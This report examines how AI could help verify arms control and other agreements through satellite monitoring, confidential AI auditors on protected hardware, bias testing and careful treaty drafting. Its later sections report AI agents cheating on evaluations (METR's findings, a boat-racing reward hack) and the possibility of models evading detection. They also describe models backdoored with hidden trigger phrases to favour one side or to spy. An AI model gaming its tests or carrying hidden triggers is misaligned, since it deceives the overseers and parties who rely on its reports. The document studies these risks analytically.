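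| Submarines | Open the launch hatches in port | How many submarines there are, and perhaps which tubes hold missiles | Whether the object in a tube is a missile or a cover |
| Bombers | Paint large codes on them | How many there are, of which type, and where | What weapons they carry |
| Warheads on missiles | Uncover the front of a missile that the other side chooses | How many re-entry vehicles it has (the cones that can hold warheads) | Whether each cone holds a warhead |
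| Warheads in storage | Stop undeclared traffic at storage sites | Vehicle tracks and heavy equipment | Whether a few warheads have moved |

The first of AI's two jobs in this scheme would be to watch air bases. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, so software would use their images to find, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes on the aircraft. Inspectors would then compare the codes with the declared locations. Morić and Korda illustrate the counting step with 2020 radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base. This one example can't show how often the software would miscount at other bases, in other seasons or when someone was trying to fool it.

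The second job is looking for unexpected movement around warhead stores. A radar satellite records the phase of the returning signal, which changes if something disturbs the ground. By comparing two passes, software can find vehicle tracks even if no satellite saw the vehicle, and then alert an inspector. Morić and Korda suggest making tracks easier to find by covering roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, which a truck would move but the wind would not.

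The inspectors would still have to decide whether an alert mattered. A state could pass off the loading of extra missiles as maintenance, so Morić and Korda propose looking for an unusual amount of such work over time. Satellites would also have to pass often enough to catch the loading. One type of large Russian missile takes about 12 hours to load into its silo, and a state that knows the satellites' orbits could try to do the work between passes.

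Image quality also limits the scheme. Good commercial satellites show details of about 30 centimetres, and at that resolution Morić and Korda could not tell whether the bumps in a submarine's open tubes were missile canisters or protective seals. American spy satellites can show details of 10 centimetres or less, as a secret image published by President Trump in 2019 showed. Images that sharp might reveal whether a silo was full, but a government would be reluctant to publish them as proof of cheating, because doing so would reveal what its satellites can do.

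Experience gives some support to the plan's larger claims. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the limits of the SALT II agreement until 1986 without on-site inspections. In 2021, researchers outside government used satellite images to find hundreds of new missile silos in China. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring could detect a major violation. But the State Department had other intelligence besides satellite images, and as far as it knew, there was no major violation to detect.

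The scheme does reasonably well on Vaynman's second test. The host decides what to uncover, and a satellite hundreds of kilometres away can't see how a warhead is built. Other countries could photograph the same weapons, so Morić and Korda would keep the viewings short and their times secret. Concealment is a more serious problem. A state could put an inflatable missile in a silo, or paint a bomber to confuse the software.

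Morić and Korda accept that their plan would at first be less likely than inspections to detect cheating. They argue that cheating large enough to matter would still be hard to hide, and that confidence would grow as each side learned the other's normal routines. They also expect the plan to be easier to negotiate than inspections.

Now that New START has ended, the United States and Russia can both add hundreds of warheads to missiles they already have. This requires no new silos, bombers or submarines, so it is much harder to see from space than building a missile field. Satellite images may show the cranes and trucks used for the work, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries unless its owner agrees to uncover it.

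## How could both sides trust the same AI system?

A government that won't let a rival's inspectors into its factories might let an AI auditor read its records instead. This is meant to ease the transparency-security trade-off, because the rival would learn the auditor's conclusion and nothing else. But the government has to believe that the auditor will keep its secrets, and the rival has to believe the answer. Both need evidence on three separate questions:

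- **Integrity:** Is the machine running the program that both sides agreed on?
- **Confidentiality:** Can anything leave the machine apart from the agreed answer?
- **Neutrality:** Does the program judge the evidence competently, and would it treat both sides alike?

Engineers have good tools for checking integrity and are making progress on confidentiality. Nobody has a comparable way to prove neutrality.

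### How a confidential audit would work

In the earlier example of a ceiling on a chemical plant's output, suppose the plant belongs to state B, and state A wants to know whether B is respecting the limit. An audit could have six steps:

1. **Agree on the questions.** The two states choose the model, its instructions, the kinds of record it will read and the fixed answers it may give, such as "over the ceiling".
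2. **Check the machine.** The audit runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Before B sends any records, both states use remote attestation to find out which program is running there.
3. **Seal the records.** B encrypts its records so that only the program in the protected area can read them. The machine also signs a fingerprint of the records, so B can't replace them later without A noticing.
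4. **Examine them.** The model reads the records and can ask B for more.
5. **Release the answer.** A filter blocks everything except the permitted answers, and both states receive the result.
6. **Delete the records.** The operators erase the machine's memory and cut the power.

Remote attestation relies on a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. State A sends the machine a random number. The machine combines this number with the program's hash and signs the two with a secret key built into the chip:

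signed statement = Sign<sub>key</sub>(Hash(program), random number)

A checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. The random number shows that the statement is not a copy of an old one.

B also has to limit how many questions A can ask. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 of them could pick out one location from about a million, since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576.

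Attestation can show that the auditor read the records B submitted, but not that the records are accurate. B has the same kind of reason to mislead an auditor as to mislead a mediator, and could keep two sets of books. The auditor could look for contradictions, for instance between the plant's electricity bills and its reported output, but a careful forger would change both.

Forethought suggests the earliest uses may be in business. An AI auditor could confirm that the documents a company withholds in a lawsuit are legally privileged. It could also confirm that the company's products were ethically sourced, without naming the suppliers.

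### From a proposal to a working system

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of arrangement a "trusted capable model environment". The model must keep nothing between jobs, information must flow only along agreed paths, and the parties must trust the model and believe it can do the task. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model examines the company's code and database and can answer only yes or no.

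Cryptographic methods already let two parties compute an answer from secret data without trusting a third party. These methods come with mathematical proofs, but they need an exact description of the calculation, and nobody can write one for "stored in a way that would endanger the customer". A language model can work from that ordinary wording. Shumailov and colleagues accept that this gives the parties a weaker guarantee, because it depends on how well the model and the system around it work.

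In September 2026, Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, described a working version, which they tested on three tasks:

- **Questions about a private document.** One party supplies a document, and others ask questions about it without learning the details its owner has marked as secret.
- **Common features of private collections.** Several parties learn which categories of item they all hold, but not the items. Two banks could find out that they had both flagged shell companies without naming any accounts.
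- **Searches of a private database.** A party gets an answer from someone else's records, and the machine's operator can't tell which records mattered.

Protected hardware doesn't stop a model from putting a secret in its answer, so Duddu and He added two defences. To prevent word-for-word leaks, they disturbed the model's internal calculations during training in whatever way was most likely to make it reveal the secret, and the model learned to withhold it anyway. To catch paraphrases, another language model checks each answer and rewrites it if it seems to reveal the secret.

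The system ran on three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table gives the range across the three. The accuracy score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the answers match the correct ones. The leaks include paraphrases.

| Task | Accuracy without defences | Accuracy with defences | Leaks under attack without defences | Leaks under attack with defences |
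|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Common features | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Database searches | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

The defences reduce accuracy only slightly, except that one model's score on the common-features task fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They also slow the system down. A model takes two or three seconds to answer a question about a document. The check adds about nine seconds, and a rewrite adds another 29. Attestation adds less than 0.2 per cent. Cryptographic methods are far slower, and one that Duddu and He cite takes about five minutes to produce a single word or part of a word.

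Database searches are more seriously limited because the system reads every record in a fixed order to hide which ones matter. Duddu and He say this becomes impractical above about 100,000 records, and a weapons programme could easily have more.

A leak rate of 3 per cent is also too high if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95 per cent. Duddu and He say their figures are a lower bound, because they counted only secrets that an automatic tool had marked, such as names, places and dates. A military secret may instead be a pattern, such as a series of fuel deliveries that reveals a hidden base. The same type of model both checked the answers for leaks and scored the paraphrased ones, so it may have missed the same leaks twice.

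An AI arms control auditor could avoid much of the danger of leaking secrets by choosing from a few fixed answers instead of writing sentences that could contain them.

### Trusting the chip and whoever holds it

Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the chip's manufacturer. Two firms might reasonably do so, but rival states would find it harder. The prototype relies on attestation from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. In an audit between the United States and China, Chinese officials would have to believe that neither company had given its signing keys to the US government. Anyone with those keys could sign a false statement about the program, and it would pass every check. Proposals to build verification hardware into AI chips face the same difficulty.

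Duddu and He also leave out most side-channel attacks, in which someone learns a secret from physical clues such as a calculation's timing, power use or radio emissions. They do address timing, by making the model produce answers of a fixed length so that no one can infer the content from the time an answer takes. They leave other attacks on the hardware to separate defences.

These attacks are easier for whoever has the machine. B's engineers may find a way to tamper with the audit if B keeps it, and A's engineers may find a way to extract B's records if A keeps it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host that both sides trust, and Forethought suggests working on ways to show both parties what code is running on a computer in the same room as them.

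Erasing the records is also hard. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that there was no guarantee that leading AI chips kept their memory confidential or retained nothing after a job, so operators would have to isolate the chips and switch them off and on again. They describe a hypothetical chip that can run only one published model. The parties would X-ray it, compare it with its blueprints and put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Cutting the power would clear its memory.

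### An inventor and a buyer

Firms have a more immediate use for this technology. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, but a buyer who has heard the idea can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), whose name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement), proposes that each side send an AI delegate into a trusted execution environment. The inventor's delegate reveals everything to the buyer's delegate, and the two bargain over a price. If they agree, the buyer pays the inventor and receives the invention. Otherwise the machine deletes the conversation.

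Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, but the inventor could earn only 40 without the buyer. A sale adds 60, and if the two sides split this equally, the buyer pays 70 and gains 30. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the inventor receives (1 + *α*)/2 of the invention's value, where *α* is the fraction the inventor could earn alone, here 0.4. Without protection, the inventor doesn't disclose the invention to the buyer and earns 40, while the buyer gets nothing.

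The inventor could instead use cryptography to prove selected facts, but the buyer might not know which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who gets proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol and assumes it is a forklift, when it is an elephant. A delegate that inspected the whole invention would identify what else needed checking.

They also calculate how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. The parties split the secret among several providers of protected hardware, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If the parties detect each provider's breach with probability *p*, the theft goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. Each thief gains an equal share of the secret's value if nobody notices, and pays a penalty *C* if somebody does. The secret is safe if its value is no more than

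*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>.

If the penalty is $10 million and each breach has a 50% chance of being detected, one provider can protect a secret worth $10 million, while three can protect one worth $210 million. The penalty deters firms because a court can collect it. A fine would do much less to deter an intelligence agency from stealing a rival's military secrets.

Delegates can also make mistakes. A spending limit on the buyer's delegate prevents very large overpayments, and the inventor's delegate can reject offers that are too low. Stephenson and colleagues show that both sides can still gain if the errors are moderate, but they did not test this with actual AI delegates.

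Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how much language models disclose when they act for inventors. Ten models answered a buyer's questions about ten inventions. The researchers varied what they told each model about its surroundings, and another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1.

| What the inventor's model was told | Average disclosure |
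|---|---|
| The environment is not protected | 0.30 |
| The environment is protected | 0.45 |
| It is protected, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is protected, but the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. After a successful one, seven disclosed more and three less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71 per cent. The checks were simulated, so these results show how the models reacted but don't test the hardware.

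The rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is a concern because nothing supported the claim of protection. A dishonest buyer who controlled the machine could add a sentence saying it was secure. A safer arrangement would leave this decision to ordinary software, which could verify the signature and withhold the invention if the check failed.

### Why attestation does not establish neutrality

If A and B agree on a model that favours A, attestation will prove only that the model ran as agreed. To find out whether it is biased, they have to test how it behaves.

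Researchers have begun to test language models on foreign policy decisions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 scenarios about using force, intervening abroad, cooperating and forming alliances. Putting different countries into the same scenarios produced 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

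These models could therefore give two governments different advice because of the countries' names. Jensen and colleagues point out, however, that foreign policy questions often have no objectively correct answer, so the benchmark can show that models treat countries differently but not which treatment is right.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used 722 records from the UN Security Council to test four models on its five permanent members. In one test, the models ranked the five by how much they contributed to matters such as human rights and arms control, or by how badly they behaved. To provide a standard of comparison, Choi and colleagues calculated their own ranking from the countries' votes. All four models ranked China lower than its votes implied in at least six of seven subject areas, and ranked the United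 States higher in at least six. One of the four was Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a government can't assume that a model made in its own country will be biased in its favor.

The result depends heavily on the standard. Choi and colleagues scored countries by their votes on draft resolutions that the Council did not adopt. They gave credit for voting in favour and a larger penalty for voting against, then adjusted for who had proposed the drafts. This ranked China first in most subject areas. A diplomat who thought the United States had been right to block a draft would reject that ranking and see less bias in the models.

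In another test, Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, told each model that one permanent member had vetoed them, and asked which one. The models named Russia in roughly 37 to 89 per cent of cases and almost never named Britain. Choi and colleagues count this as bias against Russia, since nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But the models had to name someone, and Russia has used its veto far more often than Britain in recent decades. Relying on reputation in this way would be dangerous in an auditor, which should judge B by B's records.

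The direction of bias also changed from test to test. When the models voted on behalf of each country, GPT-4o-mini's votes for China were much more negative than China's real votes, while the other three models' were slightly more positive. Neither benchmark included the most capable models of late 2026 or a task that involved examining confidential records.

An auditor's neutrality should be easier to test than an adviser's, because many of the questions put to an auditor have correct answers. A and B could write records for imaginary plants whose output they know, and count how often the model reports false violations or misses real ones for each side. They could also swap the countries' names and see whether the answers change. The records would have to look realistic in both countries' languages and accounting styles, since a model could recognise a country from these even without seeing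 its name.

Even thorough tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. A developer could train a model to favour one country whenever a certain phrase appears in the records, and the testers might never use that phrase. Publishing the model would not rule out such a trigger, because nobody can yet translate its billions of parameters into a list of rules.

Publishing the model would also help a cheat. Shumailov and colleagues note that fully checking protected hardware generally requires open models and open code, but that open models make it easier to prepare misleading inputs in advance. B could try thousands of versions of its records on its own copy until one produced the result "within the ceiling". If some code has to stay private, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could examine it inside the protected hardware and report any problems, though they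 call this only a soft guarantee.

### What warhead inspectors do about the same distrust

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to know whether an object is a real warhead, but a radiation measurement detailed enough to prove it could also reveal the warhead's design. The scientists' solutions combine several ideas.

An information barrier is a device that takes a measurement, keeps the data inside and shows only a green or red light. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. Britain and Norway therefore designed and built a prototype together, using components simple enough for both sides to examine.

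Random selection protects against tampering that happens after the design is finished. In an AI audit, B might supply ten identical computers, from which A randomly picks one for the audit and three others to take apart. If B tampers with two of the ten, the chance that A uses a tampered computer and finds nothing wrong with the other three is 2/10 × 56/84, or about 13 per cent. No other number of tampered computers gives B a better chance. This assumes that A would recognise tampering in the computers it takes apart, which is difficult with an AI chip that has tens of billions of transistors.

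Zero-knowledge methods avoid recording the secret. In a design that Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in 2014, neutrons pass through the inspected object and add to the counts on a set of detectors. The host secretly loads each detector beforehand with a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead would bring it up to a fixed total. If the total is 1,000 and a real warhead adds 300 at one detector, the host loads 700 there. A real warhead then produces 1,000 on every detector, apart from random noise, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape.

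A dishonest host could load the detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector decides at random which one to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead known to be real. A host with a fake has to guess the inspector's choice, which will succeed half the time in one round but only once in 1,024 attempts over ten rounds.

Governments have tried information barriers in exercises but have not used one to count warheads under a treaty. The methods only partly suit AI auditing. Joint design and random selection could help two states trust the computer. But the zero-knowledge test works because "identical to this warhead" has an exact physical meaning, while "over the ceiling" may depend on how someone reads an ambiguous ledger.

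### Simpler systems and second opinions

A smaller model is easier to run on a machine that both sides can control. Duddu and He fit their models and the leak checker on a single AI chip, and the machine could compute a model's fingerprint in about a minute. But even a model with 8 billion parameters is too large for anyone to read, and smaller models aren't necessarily more neutral. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the smallest models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark and one of the most likely to escalate.

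The two states would gain more by limiting what the language model decides. In the plant example, the model could find the production figures and note where each one came from. A short conventional program could then add them up and compare the total with the ceiling, and experts from both states could check every line of the program. The model could still misread a figure or leave one out, but people could check a sample of its work against the original pages.

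A test by Shumailov and colleagues supports this division of labour. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether any two connected points in a coloured network had the same colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time, but it did better at writing a program to do the checking.

This approach works well for quantities that appear in records. It would help much less with questions such as whether a laboratory's research has a military purpose, because no short program can answer them.

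Each state could instead bring its own model. Both models would read the same records inside the protected machine, which would release an answer only if their answers matched. If A's own model found that B was within the ceiling, A would have good reason to believe it. Human inspectors would review any disagreement.

Agreement between models would give less reason to trust them if they shared the same faults. In Choi and colleagues' ranking test, models from American, French and Chinese companies all placed China below the chosen standard, so two models from different countries could agree and both be biased.

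State A could also use its model to spy. It could secretly train the model to answer "over the ceiling" whenever the records mentioned a second plant, and A would learn from the disagreement that the plant existed. B could prevent this by insisting on examining A's model first, but B could then practise deceiving the model.

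## What happens when the task or the agreement is badly specified?

An AI auditor could run on secure hardware, treat both sides alike and still give a useless answer, because the states asked it the wrong question. This is misspecification, a gap between what a system or agreement is told to pursue or measure and what the parties want. Suppose again that states A and B have agreed on a ceiling for the output of B's chemical plant. Three different errors could spoil the arrangement:

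- **The delegate has the wrong preferences.** B tells its AI delegate to get the highest ceiling it can. The delegate succeeds by offering A's inspectors the run of the site, including a military laboratory that nobody had thought to mention.
- **The monitor has the wrong measure.** The states count the lorries that leave the plant. They allow 100 a month because each lorry carries 10 tonnes. B buys 20-tonne lorries and doubles its output without exceeding the count.
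- **The agreement is silent.** The text sets a ceiling for this plant and no other, so B builds another plant.

B can catch the delegate's mistake by reading the deal before signing it. A can correct the lorry count with a weighbridge, if B allows one. The new plant is the hardest problem, because B has broken no rule and every system is working as designed. A needs a new agreement, which B has good reason to refuse.

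Reading the deal is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. People's stated priorities can shift during a dispute, as the jersey sellers' did, and a delegate may learn to please its principal instead of serving the principal's interests, which Forethought regards as an unsolved problem. A minister who relies on the delegate's account of the trade-offs could approve a bad deal, so a second adviser should also read the terms.

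### Why no contract covers everything

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives that developers give AI systems with the contracts that people write. Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

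The equivalent in economics would be a complete contingent contract, which states what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts fall far short. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. People can't imagine every case, and writing down the ones they can takes time and money. A court may also be unable to verify some of the facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards, like incomplete contracts, are routine and largely unavoidable.

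Some gaps are deliberate. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or they may leave a question for a court. One party may also avoid a subject because raising it would reveal private information. If B is already planning its new plant, it won't propose a clause about new plants. An AI drafting tool could suggest the clause to both sides, but B could still reject it.

Contracts work despite their gaps because people rely on law and social norms to fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker on the same terms walks around it. She expects that if she broke it she would have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, and she knows that a court would read a duty of care into her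 contract. The right action also depends on the setting, since nobody may care about the vase if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies.

A modern language model has been trained on enough text to predict that people dislike broken vases, so ignorance of unstated preferences is less of a problem than it was in 2018. But confining the model creates a different problem, because an auditor that can give only a few fixed answers about the ceiling can't report the new plant, even if the records mention it and its model would identify it as important.

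Rivals also have fewer shared ways to fill gaps in an agreement. Firms in the same country share contract law and a court that can apply it, while hostile governments may disagree about both the purpose of their treaty and who should interpret it.

### Warships built to the limit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows what can happen when an agreement leaves something out. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy wanted to stop an expensive race to build capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty's text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these main limits:

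| Type of ship | Total tonnage for each country | Largest single ship | Largest guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | US and Britain 525,000; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | US and Britain 135,000; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 | 27,000 tons, with an exception for two ships | 8 inches |
| Other warships | No limit | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

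A navy could therefore build as many cruisers as it could afford. It also had reason to make each one as large as the treaty allowed, since a smaller ship might have to fight a rival's 10,000-ton one. *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on GlobalSecurity.org, describes the limit as both an upper and a lower bound on new designs. The U.S. Naval Institute (1931) credited the conference with creating this type of ship.

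The effect was visible within three years. A December 1924 newspaper report, *NAVAL ARMAMENTS*, said that the United States was proposing eight new cruisers, Japan and France six each, and Italy two. It quoted an American officer, Captain Knox, predicting that the cruisers would "make a mockery of the Washington Conference" by upsetting the agreed ratios between the fleets.

A monitoring system would have found nothing wrong. According to a later history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the powers scrapped ships exactly as the treaty directed, and their naval spending fell. The treaty slowed the race it was meant to stop, but part of the competition moved to types of ship whose numbers it did not limit.

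Better drafting software would not have helped much, because the negotiators knew about the gap. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, notes that the original American proposal had extended the battleship ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States tried again at Geneva in 1927, but the talks failed after the British and Americans disagreed about the size, guns and number of cruisers. In London in 1930, the governments capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. By then the Depression had given all three a strong reason to save money.

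A smaller gap in the 1922 treaty was easier to close. The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one didn't count towards a country's total. The London treaty of 1930, which Japan also signed, extended the definition to carriers of any size. A 1936 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, also covers carriers "whatever their displacement". But Japan had walked out of the talks that January after failing to win parity with the other two navies, so no treaty definition of a carrier applied to it once the earlier treaties lapsed at the end of 1936.

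### Cars that passed the test

Unlike the naval powers, which exploited a gap in the rules, Volkswagen broke the rules and exploited a gap in the test. US law already banned defeat devices, which switch off or weaken a car's emission controls. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the controls fully on only during them. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' list of clues the software used, including the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

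The Volkswagen cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard on the road, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The regulators wanted clean exhaust on the road, but they relied on a standard laboratory test that the manufacturer knew in detail. More precise instruments would only have confirmed that the cars passed the test.

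Outsiders found the first evidence. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions about the cars' emissions, and regulators then investigated. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, about seven years after it began selling the cars. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the final number of vehicles was about 590,000, the agency announced checks for defeat devices a week after its first accusation, and Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

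A regulator can impose a new test and punish a company that fails it, but a government that finds the same trick in a rival's missile programme must either persuade the rival to accept a new test or retaliate.

### AI agents that exploit the scoring

Somebody at Volkswagen had to design the software that cheated, but an AI agent may find a way to cheat without being asked. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of doing the task as intended.

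METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

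METR considers none of these figures robust, and it thinks the instructions and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate might be quite different in other work. The tests used software tasks, not treaties or contracts, but the same problem could arise wherever an agent is given a target and a way of measuring it. If B told an agent to raise production while keeping the lorry count below 100, the agent might order larger lorries, and B's own government might not realise that this evaded the agreement.

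METR warns that if future models show far fewer visible faults, such as cheating, they may have learned to avoid detection.

### A threshold that goes out of date

An agreement can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Suppose two states agree to inspect every AI training run that uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because a capability that worries them needs that much computing today. If better methods cut this requirement to a third each year, then after two years the capability will need about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a ninth of the original amount, and a developer could reach it without triggering an inspection.

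The threefold rate is plausible but uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, a reduction of slightly less than threefold a year. Its estimates of the halving time ranged from five to 14 months. After two years, the capability would need about 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at the fastest rate and 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the slowest. Epoch's data ended in 2023, so the estimates may not apply to newer models.

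The states could lower the threshold automatically by a factor of three each year. But if the computation needed for the capability actually fell fivefold a year, it would be only 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations after two years, and training runs of that size would still escape inspection. If it fell only twofold a year, it would be 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and inspectors would spend time on runs too small to produce the capability. An automatic schedule reduces the drift, but someone would still need to check whether the threshold makes sense.

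### Review clauses and extra measures

A review clause commits the parties to look at the terms again. The Washington treaty's clause provided for a conference on technical developments eight years after the treaty took effect. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, but it lets the European Commission change that threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds. The Commission doesn't need the consent of the companies it regulates, whereas rival states need each other's consent to change a treaty between them.

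It therefore matters whether the agreement continues or expires if the review fails. Suppose an agreement was meant to be worth 20 a year to each side, but a loophole makes it worth 30 to B and 5 to A. If the agreement continues until both sides agree to change it, B can refuse to close the loophole. If it expires unless both renew it, B risks losing all 30 and would be better off accepting a repaired agreement than having none. This gives A more bargaining power, but it doesn't guarantee a repair. A also prefers the flawed agreement to none, so B may hold out, and both could lose the agreement's benefits if neither gives way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the general point that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one.

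Extra measures can make evasion harder. If A could also see the plant's electricity use and purchases of raw materials, B could no longer hide the extra output just by using larger lorries. It would also have to falsify several records consistently. Unannounced checks help too, since Volkswagen's software relied on recognising test conditions. But states often refuse extra access for security reasons, and adding more alarms also increases the number of false alarms.

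Extra measures also can't cover everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test preparation and less creative teaching. Sometimes the employer does better with a weaker incentive for the task it can measure. A and B could apply this by treating a high lorry count as a reason for talks rather than automatic penalties. This would weaken B's incentive to manipulate the count, but also its incentive to keep lorry numbers down.

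### Asking someone to interpret the terms

Unlike a lorry counter, an AI adjudicator can take account of what the parties meant. In Forethought's sketch, both parties confirm the system's interpretation of their agreement before signing. A and B could ask it whether the ceiling covers a new plant, and rewrite the clause if they disliked the answer. This only works for cases that somebody thinks to ask about. If a dispute arises later, either party can pay a small fee for the system to reconsider with more evidence, or a larger fee for human auditors to review the decision. As a last resort, they can go to court. Auditors also check a sample of the system's decisions.

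Forethought doubts that current AI systems have good enough judgement for high-stakes disputes, and says they can't properly handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events. Proving that a system is neutral is also difficult. Forethought suggests running an AI adjudicator alongside ordinary arbitration, with only the human decision binding, so that people could compare the results.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, has gone further by putting an AI arbitrator into service. In November 2025 it opened the service to two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, adds that both parties must opt in and that the arbitration must have begun after the launch on 3 November.

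The system reads the parties' submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award (Gorer 2026, *AI Arbitration*). A human arbitrator then reviews the draft's reasoning and accuracy and issues the final award. The AAA also describes the parties as the first level of human oversight, and says that the AI does not decide cases on its own. The service therefore tests AI drafting under human supervision more than AI judgement.

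There were few results to assess by spring 2026. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued an award as of March. A fact sheet from the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35 per cent and time savings of 20 to 25 per cent. It dates from October 2025, before the launch, so those figures can't describe completed cases under the new service. They also don't measure whether the awards are right or how often the human arbitrator has to change a draft.

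A human reviewer may also miss mistakes in a fluent draft. The AAA could test this by having some arbitrators decide the same cases without seeing the draft, then comparing their awards with those based on reviewed drafts.

### How narrow should the task be?

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke calls the AAA's tool "intentionally very narrow". Its narrow scope makes the work easier to specify and check. The system hears no witnesses, so it doesn't have to judge whether someone is lying, and when a construction contract is unclear, the arbitrator can turn to established law. The narrow scope also excludes most disputes, including nearly every dispute between states.

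Suppose a narrow auditor gets 1 per cent of the cases its designers foresaw wrong, and half of the cases they didn't foresee. A broader auditor with more discretion gets 5 per cent of the foreseen cases wrong and 10 per cent of the others. The narrow auditor makes fewer errors overall if less than about 9 per cent of cases are unforeseen.

| Share of cases that nobody foresaw | Errors by the narrow auditor | Errors by the broader auditor |
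|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 9% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

The narrow auditor does better than the broad one when fewer than about one case in 11 is unforeseen. The share of unforeseen cases could rise as technology changes, so a task that suits a one-year supply contract may be too narrow for a treaty meant to last 20 years. The comparison also treats all errors as equally serious. Rivals might accept more errors from a narrow system whose limits they understand than from a broad one that either side suspects of favouring the other.

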